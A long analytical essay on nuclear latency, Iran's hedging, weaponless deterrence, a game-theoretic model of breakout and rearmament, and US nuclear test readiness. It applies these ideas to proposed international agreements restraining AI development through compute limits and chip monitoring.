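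Fuhrmann argues that three conditions make success more likely. First, the country must be able to make fissile material, and its rivals must know that it can. Second, the stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for example, nobody had reason to think that Japan would build a bomb over it. Third, the country must reassure others that it is not already arming, for example by accepting inspections and not working on nuclear explosives or test sites.

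Reassurance matters because the threat to build a bomb deters a rival only if the country also promises not to build one as long as the rival holds back. A rival that expects the country to build a bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back, and has a reason to strike before the bomb is finished.

This condition conflicts with having the means to make fissile material. The closer a country gets to a bomb, the easier it is to believe its threat to build one and the harder it is to believe its promise not to. In work published in 2017 and 2023, the political scientist Tristan Volpe argued that a country can best use latency to win concessions in a "sweet spot", when it has become able to produce fissile material but has gone little further, because both its threat and its promise are then believable.

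Fuhrmann accepts the problem but thinks that being closer to a bomb is generally better for deterrence, as long as the country shows restraint. He and Volpe are partly talking about different things. Volpe studies how countries extract concessions, which requires rivals to give something up in return for a promise, while a country that only wants to deter attack asks them to leave things as they are. Volpe suspects that the problem affects deterrence too, and Iran's experience supports him.

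### The statistical evidence

In 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. They identified 31 countries that had developed the capacity to build a bomb, ten of which went on to build one. In a preliminary test, other countries were less likely to start military disputes with states that had this capacity. Two years later Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark used a different research design and found no significant relationship between latency and being the target of a violent dispute. They concluded that latency attracts coercion without deterring attack.

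Fuhrmann now thinks the two studies may not have been fair tests, because neither identified the conditions in which latency deters. If latency protects countries content to stop short of a bomb and endangers countries racing for one, averaging the two groups could easily produce a weak or unstable result. He also doubts that either study established cause and effect.

His 2024 book tries to fix both problems. He and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites, from laboratories to commercial plants, in the 33 countries. He then classed the countries' programmes by their aims, as either unrestrained or restrained. In an unrestrained programme, the leaders have decided to build a bomb, the project is a high national priority with broad domestic support, and nobody intends to turn back. He counts all other programmes as restrained.

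One of Fuhrmann's tests follows pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how similarity changed after one rival gained the technology with how it changed over the same period in pairs where neither did. Fuhrmann used matching and weighting to make the pairs more comparable.

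| After a country gains the technology | Restrained programme | Unrestrained programme |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy similarity with a rival | 8–12% higher | 10–32% lower |
| International crises | Fewer | Less reliable deterrence |
| Rivals' nuclear weapons | Less likely | Arms races |

Fuhrmann reports that the improvement with a restrained nuclear programme lasted at least six years, and that American allies with restrained programmes eventually received more US troops. Countries with unrestrained programmes, Fuhrmann reports, faced a significant risk of preventive attack. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), the chapter that contains much of the statistical work, also analyses fatal military disputes.

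These results support the idea that intentions matter, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Votes at the United Nations are only an indirect measure of how countries make decisions about war, and two countries can vote more alike because the latent one has moved towards its rival. A government is also more likely to race for a bomb when it feels threatened, so worsening relations may have caused some of the unrestrained programmes. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between pairs of countries, but it can't remove the effect of a threat that grows at the same time as the programme.

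Another problem with measuring restraint is that Fuhrmann coded what each country was doing, but his theory depends on what its rivals believed it was doing. Officials within a single government often disagree about what a rival is doing. Fuhrmann therefore treats the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies.

Preventive attack is a real danger. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a country seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants. Many never led to an attack, and Fuhrmann's first chapter gives reasons. A country with working enrichment plants usually has several sites to destroy, perhaps including secret ones. It can bury its plants, move centrifuges at short notice and rebuild from its scientists' knowledge. Bombing an operating site can also spread radioactive material. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each hit a single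 reactor before it was running. Fuhrmann suggested that once enrichment plants were operating, it might be too late to attack them without unacceptable consequences, but Israel and the United States bombed Iran's within a year of the book's publication.

### Japan and Germany

Japan comes close to Fuhrmann's ideal case. It can make fissile material on a large scale, it belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its facilities. Two former defence ministers have described its capacity as a deterrent. Joe Biden also used it on Japan's behalf when he was vice president, telling China's leader, Xi Jinping, that Japan could build a bomb "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea.

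Germany shows even more clearly that capacity alone does not provoke an attack. Other governments wanted to destroy Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, even though Germany's plant at Gronau has far more capacity. The WISE Uranium Project's list of the world's enrichment plants gives Gronau's capacity as 3.5 million units of enrichment work a year and Natanz's as 11,500. The list is undated and Iran later added better machines, but no plausible correction would close a 300-fold gap.

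Fuhrmann (2026) kept his three conditions in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, written in August 2026 after both attacks on Iran. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to meet those conditions. These countries can make fissile material, everyone understands that they could build a bomb quickly, and few if any foreign observers think they are doing so. He calls the path for countries seeking leverage this way "rocky and uncertain".

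It's hard to tell how much latency has contributed to these countries' safety, because all three are also under American protection. An attacker would have to fear the United States even if they had no nuclear industry. Fuhrmann himself regards American alliances as a major reason Japan and West Germany never built the bomb. The three countries' experience is good evidence that a country can keep a large reserve without being attacked for it, but much weaker evidence that the reserve protects it.

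### Iran's hedge, 2003 to 2026

Iran halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack. It then spent two decades improving its ability to enrich uranium. By October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and a regional war began, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. Brewer uses public statements, intelligence assessments and conversations with officials to trace what Iran did with this capacity.

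Nuclear latency seemed to help Iran at first. The United States declined to censure Iran at IAEA board meetings in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its programme. In January 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without a weapon.

Iran made its threats explicit in April 2024. Israel had struck an Iranian consulate in Syria, and Iran had answered with more than 300 missiles and drones. The officer responsible for defending Iran's nuclear sites then warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel responded with a limited strike that destroyed air defences near one of the sites. Iranian officials may well have thought the threat had worked.

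Over the next six months Iran lost most of its other means of hitting back. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. In October Israel also destroyed Iran's best air defences, along with machines used to make missile fuel. Iran now depended more on its nuclear option and was less able to protect it. Its officials made fewer nuclear threats, apparently because they thought threats would invite an attack, and turned to diplomacy.

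According to American and Israeli intelligence, Iranian scientists were quietly working on computer models, explosives and metallurgy that would shorten the path to a weapon. By July 2024 US intelligence had stopped saying that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a bomb. By early 2025 the scientists were reportedly exploring a cruder device that they could build faster. But American officials did not think that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had decided to build a bomb.

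Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. The United States joined in and bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. In February 2026 the two countries launched a larger attack aimed at overthrowing the government and destroying its conventional forces.

The nuclear programme was damaged but not eliminated. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. In mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a framework for ending the conflict (Global Security Review, *The Iran War and Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Later that month the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors would visit the enrichment plants (India TV News, *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon?*, 2026). But on October 27 Grossi was still asking Iran to restore access. The agency's estimate of 440.9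 kilograms dated from the day the first attack began, and it could not establish how much uranium was left or where it was, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

### Did hedging make abstention safer?

Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. The programme was advanced enough to alarm Iran's enemies and vulnerable enough to tempt them to attack. He thinks Iran's secret weapons research was a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

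There were other causes too. Israel became willing to take much greater risks after the Hamas attack, and it feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles. American policy also changed. In October 2024 the Biden administration urged Israel to spare the nuclear sites, and Israel did. In June 2025 the Trump administration approved an attack. Without a nuclear programme, Iran might still have faced air strikes because of its missiles and its support for armed groups, but it's hard to see why anyone would have bombed Fordow.

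Iran is a difficult case for Fuhrmann's theory. Brewer argues that it met all three conditions, since it could make fissile material, the stakes were high, and its leaders had not decided to build a bomb. Two months before the first attack, Fuhrmann had warned that an attack was more likely because some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was bent on building one. On that reading, Iran failed to reassure the people who mattered. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If any attack counts as proof that reassurance failed, no attack can be evidence against the theory. A fair test would have to measure what rivals believed before an attack.

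Fuhrmann had also suggested that Iran could still deter an attack by convincing its enemies that its programme would survive one, and that this might be easier than it seemed. The attack came anyway, though much of the uranium survived it. Israel apparently doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and trusted its own intelligence to detect an attempt to build a bomb in time to stop it. The ability to rebuild after an attack protects a country only if its enemies believe that it would rebuild and that they couldn't stop it.

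Even a small risk of attack can cancel the benefit of a reserve. In the earlier example, the larger reserve made joint restraint risk dominant by only 8 to 7. Suppose that keeping this reserve also exposes a restraining owner to a preventive attack, in which it would lose 10 units. If the risk is the same whatever the rival chooses, it acts as an additional running cost, which counts twice. A 5 percent chance of attack adds an expected loss of 0.5 units, and counting this twice uses up the whole margin of 1.

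A government that concludes from Iran that hedging does not reliably deter attack might build the bomb, or it might decide to keep further away from one. In *Deterrence Without the Bomb?*, Mann-Benn (2026) describes the war's apparent lesson that only a finished nuclear weapon reliably deters attack. In the Texas National Security Review's podcast *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer says he is confident that no country will see Iran as a successful model of latent deterrence to copy.

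Hedging may still help countries abstain from building a bomb. Governments often hedge because their leaders can't agree on whether to build one, and hedging is a compromise both camps can accept. Fuhrmann argues that more countries would have built nuclear weapons if latency had no political value. Iran had not built a weapon 22 years after halting its programme, although nobody can know what it would have done without a nuclear option. But as Iran's other defences failed, its leaders moved closer to a bomb to make up for the loss. Together, these changes gave Israel a stronger reason to attack and less to fear from doing so.

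## What happens when both sides keep a reserve

Iran kept the option to build nuclear weapons while its enemies already had them. The problem changes when two rivals both give something up but keep the means to return to it. Each reserve lets its owner recover faster if the other side cheats, but it also lets its owner cheat faster. Nuclear strategists have argued about this since the 1940s, because it affects whether countries could safely abolish their bombs while staying able to rebuild them.

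### Deterrence without weapons

The idea goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would run the dangerous plants but could not defend a plant against its host country, so the planners proposed spreading the plants among the major powers. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs, and the first would gain little. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea from there to the present debate. He had endorsed a version of it in 2007, as the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation.

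The writer Jonathan Schell gave the idea its best-known form, "weaponless deterrence", in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without first creating a world government. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and he thought it could help keep the peace. Countries would dismantle their weapons but keep regulated preparations for making new ones. A country that rearmed would gain nothing, because its rivals would soon rearm too. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". He insisted that the capacity to rearm must survive a surprise attack. He also thought missile defences could help by stopping the small, untested force that a cheat might build in secret.

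An obvious weak point was how quickly countries could rearm. One reader took Schell to be hoping they could do it in about a month. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defence in Britain, replied in The New York Review of Books in October 1984 that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of all its weapons. Michael Mazarr's "virtual nuclear arsenals", which he described in a 1997 book, avoid this problem. Countries would take their weapons apart but store the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material, so they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

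Schell later argued in *The Power of Abolition* that rearmament would be the only way to enforce an abolition treaty against a great power. If Russia broke the treaty, the United States could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear weapons.

### Schelling's race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to create the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought that a world where governments gave up nuclear weapons but kept the ability to rebuild them would be more dangerous than the existing balance. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) argued that if a major war looked likely, each government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their weapons, so each would start rebuilding too. The first to finish might bomb the other side's weapons facilities, or threaten to, and demand surrender. In what Schelling called "a nervous world", governments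 would anticipate this by keeping lists of targets and being ready to start rearming immediately.

As in the stag hunt, the treaty can collapse even if nobody wants to break it. Reserves raise the stakes because starting late is a severe disadvantage in a race that lasts only weeks.

Reserves are also easier to destroy than finished weapons. To stop a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to destroy the missile or the submarine. If the owner stores the warhead and the missile separately, the enemy can attack the warhead store, the missile or the route between them. Inspections increase this risk because they reveal where the warheads and missiles are. Mazarr conceded that verification and survivability conflict, and he was not sure that anyone could resolve this.

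Kenneth Waltz, another theorist of deterrence, objected that only finished weapons deter. An aggressor could seize a city such as Hamburg before its victim rearmed, then rely on the victim's reluctance to start a nuclear war over it.

Mazarr replied to the fear of a race by arguing that countries were highly unlikely to plan on launching weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford sees little basis for this confidence. A government that was losing a war and briefly had the only nuclear weapons in the world might well change its plans. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, suggested that the first weapons back on alert would steady the rest of the race. Ford points out that if weapons on alert are steadying, this is a reason not to dismantle them.

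Bollfrass (2009) argues in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that the winner of the race might gain much less than Schelling feared, because a few bombs can destroy cities but wars end when armies face defeat. This is a good argument because it reduces T. Bollfrass also expects that countries willing to disarm would have better relations and a plan for a swift conventional response to cheating. That assumes much of what needs explaining, and a conventional response against Russia or China is hard to imagine. Ford (2010) notes in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* that if countries would disarm only after their relations had greatly improved, that improvement may partly solve the stability problem. But then the peace would depend mostly on better relations, not on the reserves.

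Nobody has tested either side's prediction, because no pair of nuclear rivals has disarmed together. The nearest evidence comes from American policy since the Cold War. In 1994 the Clinton administration decided to cut deployed weapons while keeping other warheads in storage as a hedge. The Bush and Obama administrations then planned to reduce the stored warheads as the country became better able to build new ones. A reserve can evidently make a government more comfortable with reductions. But the United States had thousands of weapons throughout, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if both rivals gave up all of theirs.

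### A timing model

Much of this dispute is about whether the victim could rearm before the cheat profited. Schell expected that it could, while Schelling expected the cheat to strike first. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, asks when states would have little incentive to rearm just because they feared an adversary might. The payoffs used earlier can give one answer.

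Let e be a restrainer's exposure in months, meaning the time it needs to detect a breakout plus the time it needs to restart. Suppose that each month costs the victim 2 points and gains the racer 0.75, both measured from the payoff for joint racing, P = 4:

S = 4 − 2e

T = 4 + 0.75e

When the exposure, e, is four months, the payoffs take their standard values of S = −4 and T = 7. Joint restraint is risk dominant when R − T, which equals 6 − 0.75e, is greater than P − S, which equals 2e. This requires e to be below about 2.2 months.

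| Exposure (months) | S | T | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.75 | 28% |
| 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 47% |
| 4 | −4 | 7 | 73% |
| 6 | −8 | 8.5 | 89% |
| More than 8 | Below −12 | Above 10 | None: racing always pays more |

Shortening the exposure raises S and lowers T, so it can work even where an outside payment cannot. Cutting exposure from ten months to two turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in which restraint is the safer choice.

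Shortening detection by a month helps as much as shortening the restart by a month, but a reserve can only shorten the restart. If detection alone takes more than 2.2 months, joint restraint can't become risk dominant in this model, even if both sides could restart overnight.

Detection time also has to include how long leaders take to accept the evidence and act on it. Ford (2009), in *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*, complains that the IAEA's board took three and a half years even to mention Iran's nuclear programme to the UN Security Council. David Kay, who also contributed to the debate on virtual arsenals, argued that leaders avoid finding violations when doing so would force them to take drastic action. He cited the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. If restarting the race is the only response to a breach, officials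 have a strong reason to keep looking for an innocent explanation.

### When a larger reserve makes matters worse

The formulas assume the victim always rejoins the race. Schelling feared that the race would be over by then. Suppose a developer gains a decisive lead if it races unopposed for long enough, and call this period its dash. The victim can prevent a decisive lead only if it detects the dash and restarts before the dash ends. Larger reserves on both sides shorten the dash and the restart but not detection, so beyond some size the dash takes less time than detection and restart together.

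Suppose that detection takes one month and that a dash takes three times as long as a restart. A decisive lead is worth 12 to the racer and −12 to the other side.

| Reserve on each side | Restart (months) | Exposure (months) | Dash (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 4 | 9 | Threshold 73% |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | Threshold 47% |
| Large | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Racer wins before the victim restarts |

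Restraint is the safer choice with a medium reserve but not with a small one. A large reserve makes joint restraint unstable because it raises T to 12, above R. Under these assumptions, a reserve is too large once a restart takes less than half as long as detection. Faster detection raises this limit, so two rivals with good monitoring can safely keep larger reserves.

Missile defences might have a similar effect in the nuclear case. If the victim has them, the cheat's dash takes longer, because it needs more weapons before it can threaten anyone. But a cheat with its own defences is harder to punish.

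#### Unequal restart times

Mazarr thought differences in reaction time were perhaps the most serious problem for virtual arsenals. These differences are hard to avoid. Russia can probably make many more plutonium cores for warheads than the United States can, because it continually remanufactures its warheads while the United States maintains old ones. Countries would also have a reason to compete over who could rearm fastest, which Ford calls a "racing race".

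The timing model only partly supports this worry. If both sides have an exposure of two months, each needs to be 47 percent sure that the other will hold back. If one side's exposure is one month and the other's is three, the slower side needs to be 53 percent sure but the faster side only 35 percent, so a modest gap makes only one side more nervous. With a larger gap, once the slower side's exposure passes eight months, the faster side does better by racing even if it fully trusts its rival.

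The model leaves out what happens in a crisis, when both sides are deciding whether to move first. *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, a 2011 essay by Ford on the New Paradigms Forum website, points out that a country that expects to rearm more slowly than its rival has a reason to start sooner. The weaker side may therefore be the one to start the race, even though it fears losing.

#### Reserves that a rival can disable

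Suppose a victim can disable the racer's reserve two weeks after detecting a breakout. If detection takes a month, the racer's lead stops growing after a month and a half, even if the victim needs three months to restart. The confidence threshold is then 38 percent instead of 73.

But the racer could use the same weapon on the first day. If its victim then needed a year to rebuild, S would fall to −20 and T would rise to 13. The ability to disable a reserve therefore helps only if the victim can still retaliate after losing its own reserve. Disarmed nuclear powers would struggle to meet this condition, because they would need to retaliate with bombs they had not yet rebuilt. AI developers' home countries might find it easier, because a government doesn't need its own data centres to attack someone else's with missiles or saboteurs.

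### Two agreements for AI

Two detailed proposals for restraining AI treat reserves in almost opposite ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe. The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need no permission. The limit is low enough to prohibit a training run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

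Under the draft, nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The monitored chips could keep running existing models. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could add members. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms and, if necessary, disrupt attempts to build superintelligence elsewhere.

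A rough calculation gives the breakout times under such limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Suppose a cheat achieves half of that in practice and loses no further efficiency by spreading the work over many chips.

| Chips available (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the permitted number | 2 years | 2,000 years |
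| 10,000 hidden chips | 1 day | 3 years |
| 100,000 seized chips | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 seized chips | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Nobody knows how large a training run would produce dangerous AI, and better algorithms would shorten all these times. Still, the table shows why consolidation could help. If a dangerous run needs around 10²⁷ FLOP, a secret project with 10,000 smuggled chips would have to stay hidden for years. A government could break out much faster by seizing the monitored chips on its own soil, but it would have to expel the inspectors, which everyone would notice at once.

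Detecting cheating is still the main difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that a cheater could split a large training run among many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. It recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Physical inspections could begin immediately, but most of the other methods it examines need years of research and development. One promising method would limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, so that they could run existing models but not join a large training run efficiently. Another would seal a monitoring device in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. These safeguards would slow an honest country's restart as well as a seizure of the chips.

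If the treaty collapsed, both sides would still have their chips, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped. The danger would depend on how evenly the chips were divided. A country with ten times as many as its rival could complete the same training run in about a tenth of the time. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, which they estimate at around six months over the nearest Chinese company. They also expect a deal between the two countries alone to last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the coalition would have to watch every other possible developer.

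*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends slowing development instead of halting it. In its scenario, "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the AI Futures Project's full scenario, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction and applied to computing power.

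In the timing model, MIRI's draft mainly lengthens the dash, while Plan A mainly shortens the restart. Companies that never stopped work could speed up quickly, so they would be exposed for little longer than it takes to detect a breakout. Public research should make cheating easier to notice and keep rivals' abilities fairly equal. Like the planners of 1946, Kokotajlo and colleagues want to spread a dangerous capacity so widely that nobody gains much by seizing it.

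The weakness of this approach is that the dash to superintelligence gets shorter as AI improves. A developer in the late 2030s might be only weeks away. Having dozens of companies near the frontier also creates more potential cheats, a problem Brad Roberts called "wildfire" proliferation in the nuclear debate. If the deal collapsed at that stage, the race would resume much closer to its end than under MIRI's draft.

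At that point, Plan A would have to rely on each side's threat to destroy the other's computing power. If both sides can carry out this threat even after being attacked, neither gains by striking first, and a side that cheats loses the chips it needs to race ahead. However, a false alarm could be disastrous, and an attack on a great power's data centres could start a war. Israel and the United States were willing to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so each may doubt that the other would attack over a suspicious training run. The threat might also weaken as superintelligence gets closer, if the leading side's AI can help it defend or hide its chips.

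## Readiness programmes: how the United States prepared to resume nuclear testing

The United States has twice stopped testing nuclear weapons even though a rival might continue, whereas nobody has tried virtual arsenals or an AI treaty. The United States entered the first moratorium, in 1958, with little preparation for resuming tests. After the Soviet Union resumed first, American military leaders would support a treaty only if the country maintained the ability to test again.

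### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States stopped testing at the end of October 1958 and the Soviet Union a few days later, while they negotiated a test ban with Britain in Geneva. No treaty bound either country. President Eisenhower declared the American moratorium over at the end of 1959, promising only to give notice before testing again. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then pledged not to test unless Western countries did. France, which had promised nothing, began testing in 1960, which gave the Soviet government a grievance. On August 30, 1961, Soviet radio announced that tests would resume, and the first explosion came two days later. The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest bomb ever exploded.

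Ogle (1985), a physicist who helped to run the American tests, describes in his history *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* how unprepared the United States was to resume testing. It had dismantled most of its test equipment and disbanded the task force that ran its Pacific tests. In the spring of 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's bombs, began planning for a restart. Officials kept this quiet because a leak might suggest that the United States was negotiating in bad faith, and they charged work on test holes and tunnels to a research programme on detecting underground explosions. In mid-August they thought they could carry out perhaps four tests with useful measurements. At the end of the month they still had not authorized anyone to drill vertical test holes.

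Even so, the United States tested underground on September 15, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion and ten days after President Kennedy gave the order. The official in charge told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than the data. Ogle died before finishing the book, and his editors attribute the quick response largely to luck, because the laboratories had kept their test experts busy with nuclear rockets, peaceful uses of nuclear explosions and detection research.

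No similar work had kept the atmospheric test teams together, and the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. Lack of preparation explains only part of the delay. In September 1961 the commission's general manager estimated that large tests overseas would take at least three months to prepare, but Kennedy also faced strong political objections to tests that spread fallout.

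### What the Soviet restart cost

The people who ran the tests remembered the episode as a near disaster. In 1985 Robert Thorn, deputy director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that the laboratory had certified some untested designs during the moratorium and later found that some of them did not work. Ogle's editors argue that if the moratorium had continued, a large part of the American stockpile would have had serious problems by the mid-1960s.

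These people opposed a complete test ban. Most of the harm they describe came from not testing, so the United States would have suffered it even if the Soviet Union had kept its word. In the payoffs used earlier, this ongoing harm from restraint reduces R as well as S.

The loss from being exploited seems to have been smaller. In August 1961, weeks before the Soviet restart, a panel of scientists told Kennedy that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. In August 1963, the country's military leaders judged in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the Soviet Union was ahead in high-yield weapons and in knowledge of their effects, but that the United States was clearly ahead in its overall ability to wage strategic nuclear war. The existing American arsenal made a Soviet lead in testing much less dangerous.

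The evidence about staffing at the laboratories is conflicting. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a record of the 1963 treaty debate, cites testimony that they added staff during the moratorium, while Thorn recalled that the weapons programme lost many people. Both could be true, because the laboratories had moved people to other projects.

### The safeguards of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Joint Chiefs wanted to be sure that successful Soviet cheating could not seriously upset the military balance. They considered the treaty's 90-day withdrawal clause satisfactory, but worried that the Soviet Union might abandon the treaty abruptly and begin a long series of atmospheric tests. They supported the treaty on condition that the government adopted four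 safeguards:

- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories with research interesting enough to attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better detection of Soviet tests

Kennedy had explained in 1962 that laboratories needed such a safeguard because top scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and because a large laboratory could not stay alert while it waited for another country to break an agreement. Underground testing gave the scientists real work in the meantime.

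The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a congressional hearing that October, gives the cost of being ready to resume testing. The Atomic Energy Commission expected to spend $121 million over 20 months on aircraft, instruments, rockets and a test base on Johnston Island in the Pacific. After that, staying ready would cost $20 million to $25 million a year, about 3 percent of what the commission spent on running its weapons programme. Craig Hosmer, a congressman on the committee, thought all the safeguards together would need about $1 billion in capital and another $250 million a year.

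This readiness did not last. Officials later cut contractor support by about half and ended joint exercises with the military. By 1975 the Air Force had withdrawn its support, and President Ford had deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. According to Ogle's editors, readiness could no longer compete for money once atmospheric tests seemed unlikely. Anyone who restrains AI development and has to pay for a reserve every year could face the same problem, because the reserve looks most wasteful while restraint is working.

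### Stockpile stewardship

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992 and has observed a voluntary moratorium since. In August 1995 President Clinton endorsed a treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions, however small. He made a new set of safeguards a condition of joining it (White House, 1995). He also said he would be prepared to withdraw and resume testing if officials could no longer certify that US nuclear weapons were safe and reliable.

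The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) again promised strong laboratories, but the treaty would ban underground tests. Stockpile stewardship, a programme that began in 1993, took their place. It uses computer models, inspections of old weapons and laboratory experiments to check that the weapons still work. Some of the experiments are subcritical, meaning they use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Every year the heads of the three weapons laboratories and of US Strategic Command assess the stockpile.

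Stewardship applies the lesson that Ogle's editors drew from 1961, that experts stay available if they have closely related and useful work. A test site in storage only shortens the restart, which raises S. Stewardship also supplies some of the knowledge that tests used to supply, so the country loses less under joint restraint, which raises R as well.

The United States has done less to preserve its ability to test quickly. The 1997 safeguard required only a "basic capability" to resume testing. A 1993 presidential directive set a target of 24 to 36 months, which was still the goal three decades later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The youngest engineers who worked on the last test are now approaching retirement.

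| Period | Type of test | Time to resume |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Underground | 2 weeks after the first Soviet test |
| 1961–62 | Atmospheric | Almost 8 months after the first Soviet test |
| 1963 target | Atmospheric, existing weapon | 2 months from the decision |
| 1963 target | Atmospheric, new design | 3 months from the decision |
| 1963 target | Atmospheric, weapon effects | 6 months from the decision |
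| Since 1993 | Underground, full test | 24–36 months from the decision |

Stewardship costs far more than the readiness programme of the 1960s. Congress funds it as part of weapons activities, which received $6.4 billion in the 2010 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and $8.8 billion in 2016. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the programme, has a budget of $25.4 billion for 2026 and has requested $32.8 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That budget also covers naval reactors and nonproliferation work. None of these figures measures the cost of being ready to test, because the United States would have to maintain its weapons anyway.

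### The 2025 order to resume testing

At the end of October 2025, President Trump told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the order referred to tests without a nuclear explosion, but the Arms Control Association noted that the White House had not confirmed this.

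The order was apparently a response to alleged cheating. In 2021 the State Department had concluded that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small nuclear tests, and in February 2026 an American official said that China had done so. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) also reports that Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, thinks such tests would provide extra information but are not needed for stewardship.

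The United States could not have resumed full testing quickly. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41* gives six to ten months for a simple explosion and repeats the official range of 24 to 36 months for a full test. The United States might also have gained little by resuming. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow an American test with tests of their own and use the opportunity to catch up. If they are right, joint restraint is worth more to the United States than a brief lead in testing.

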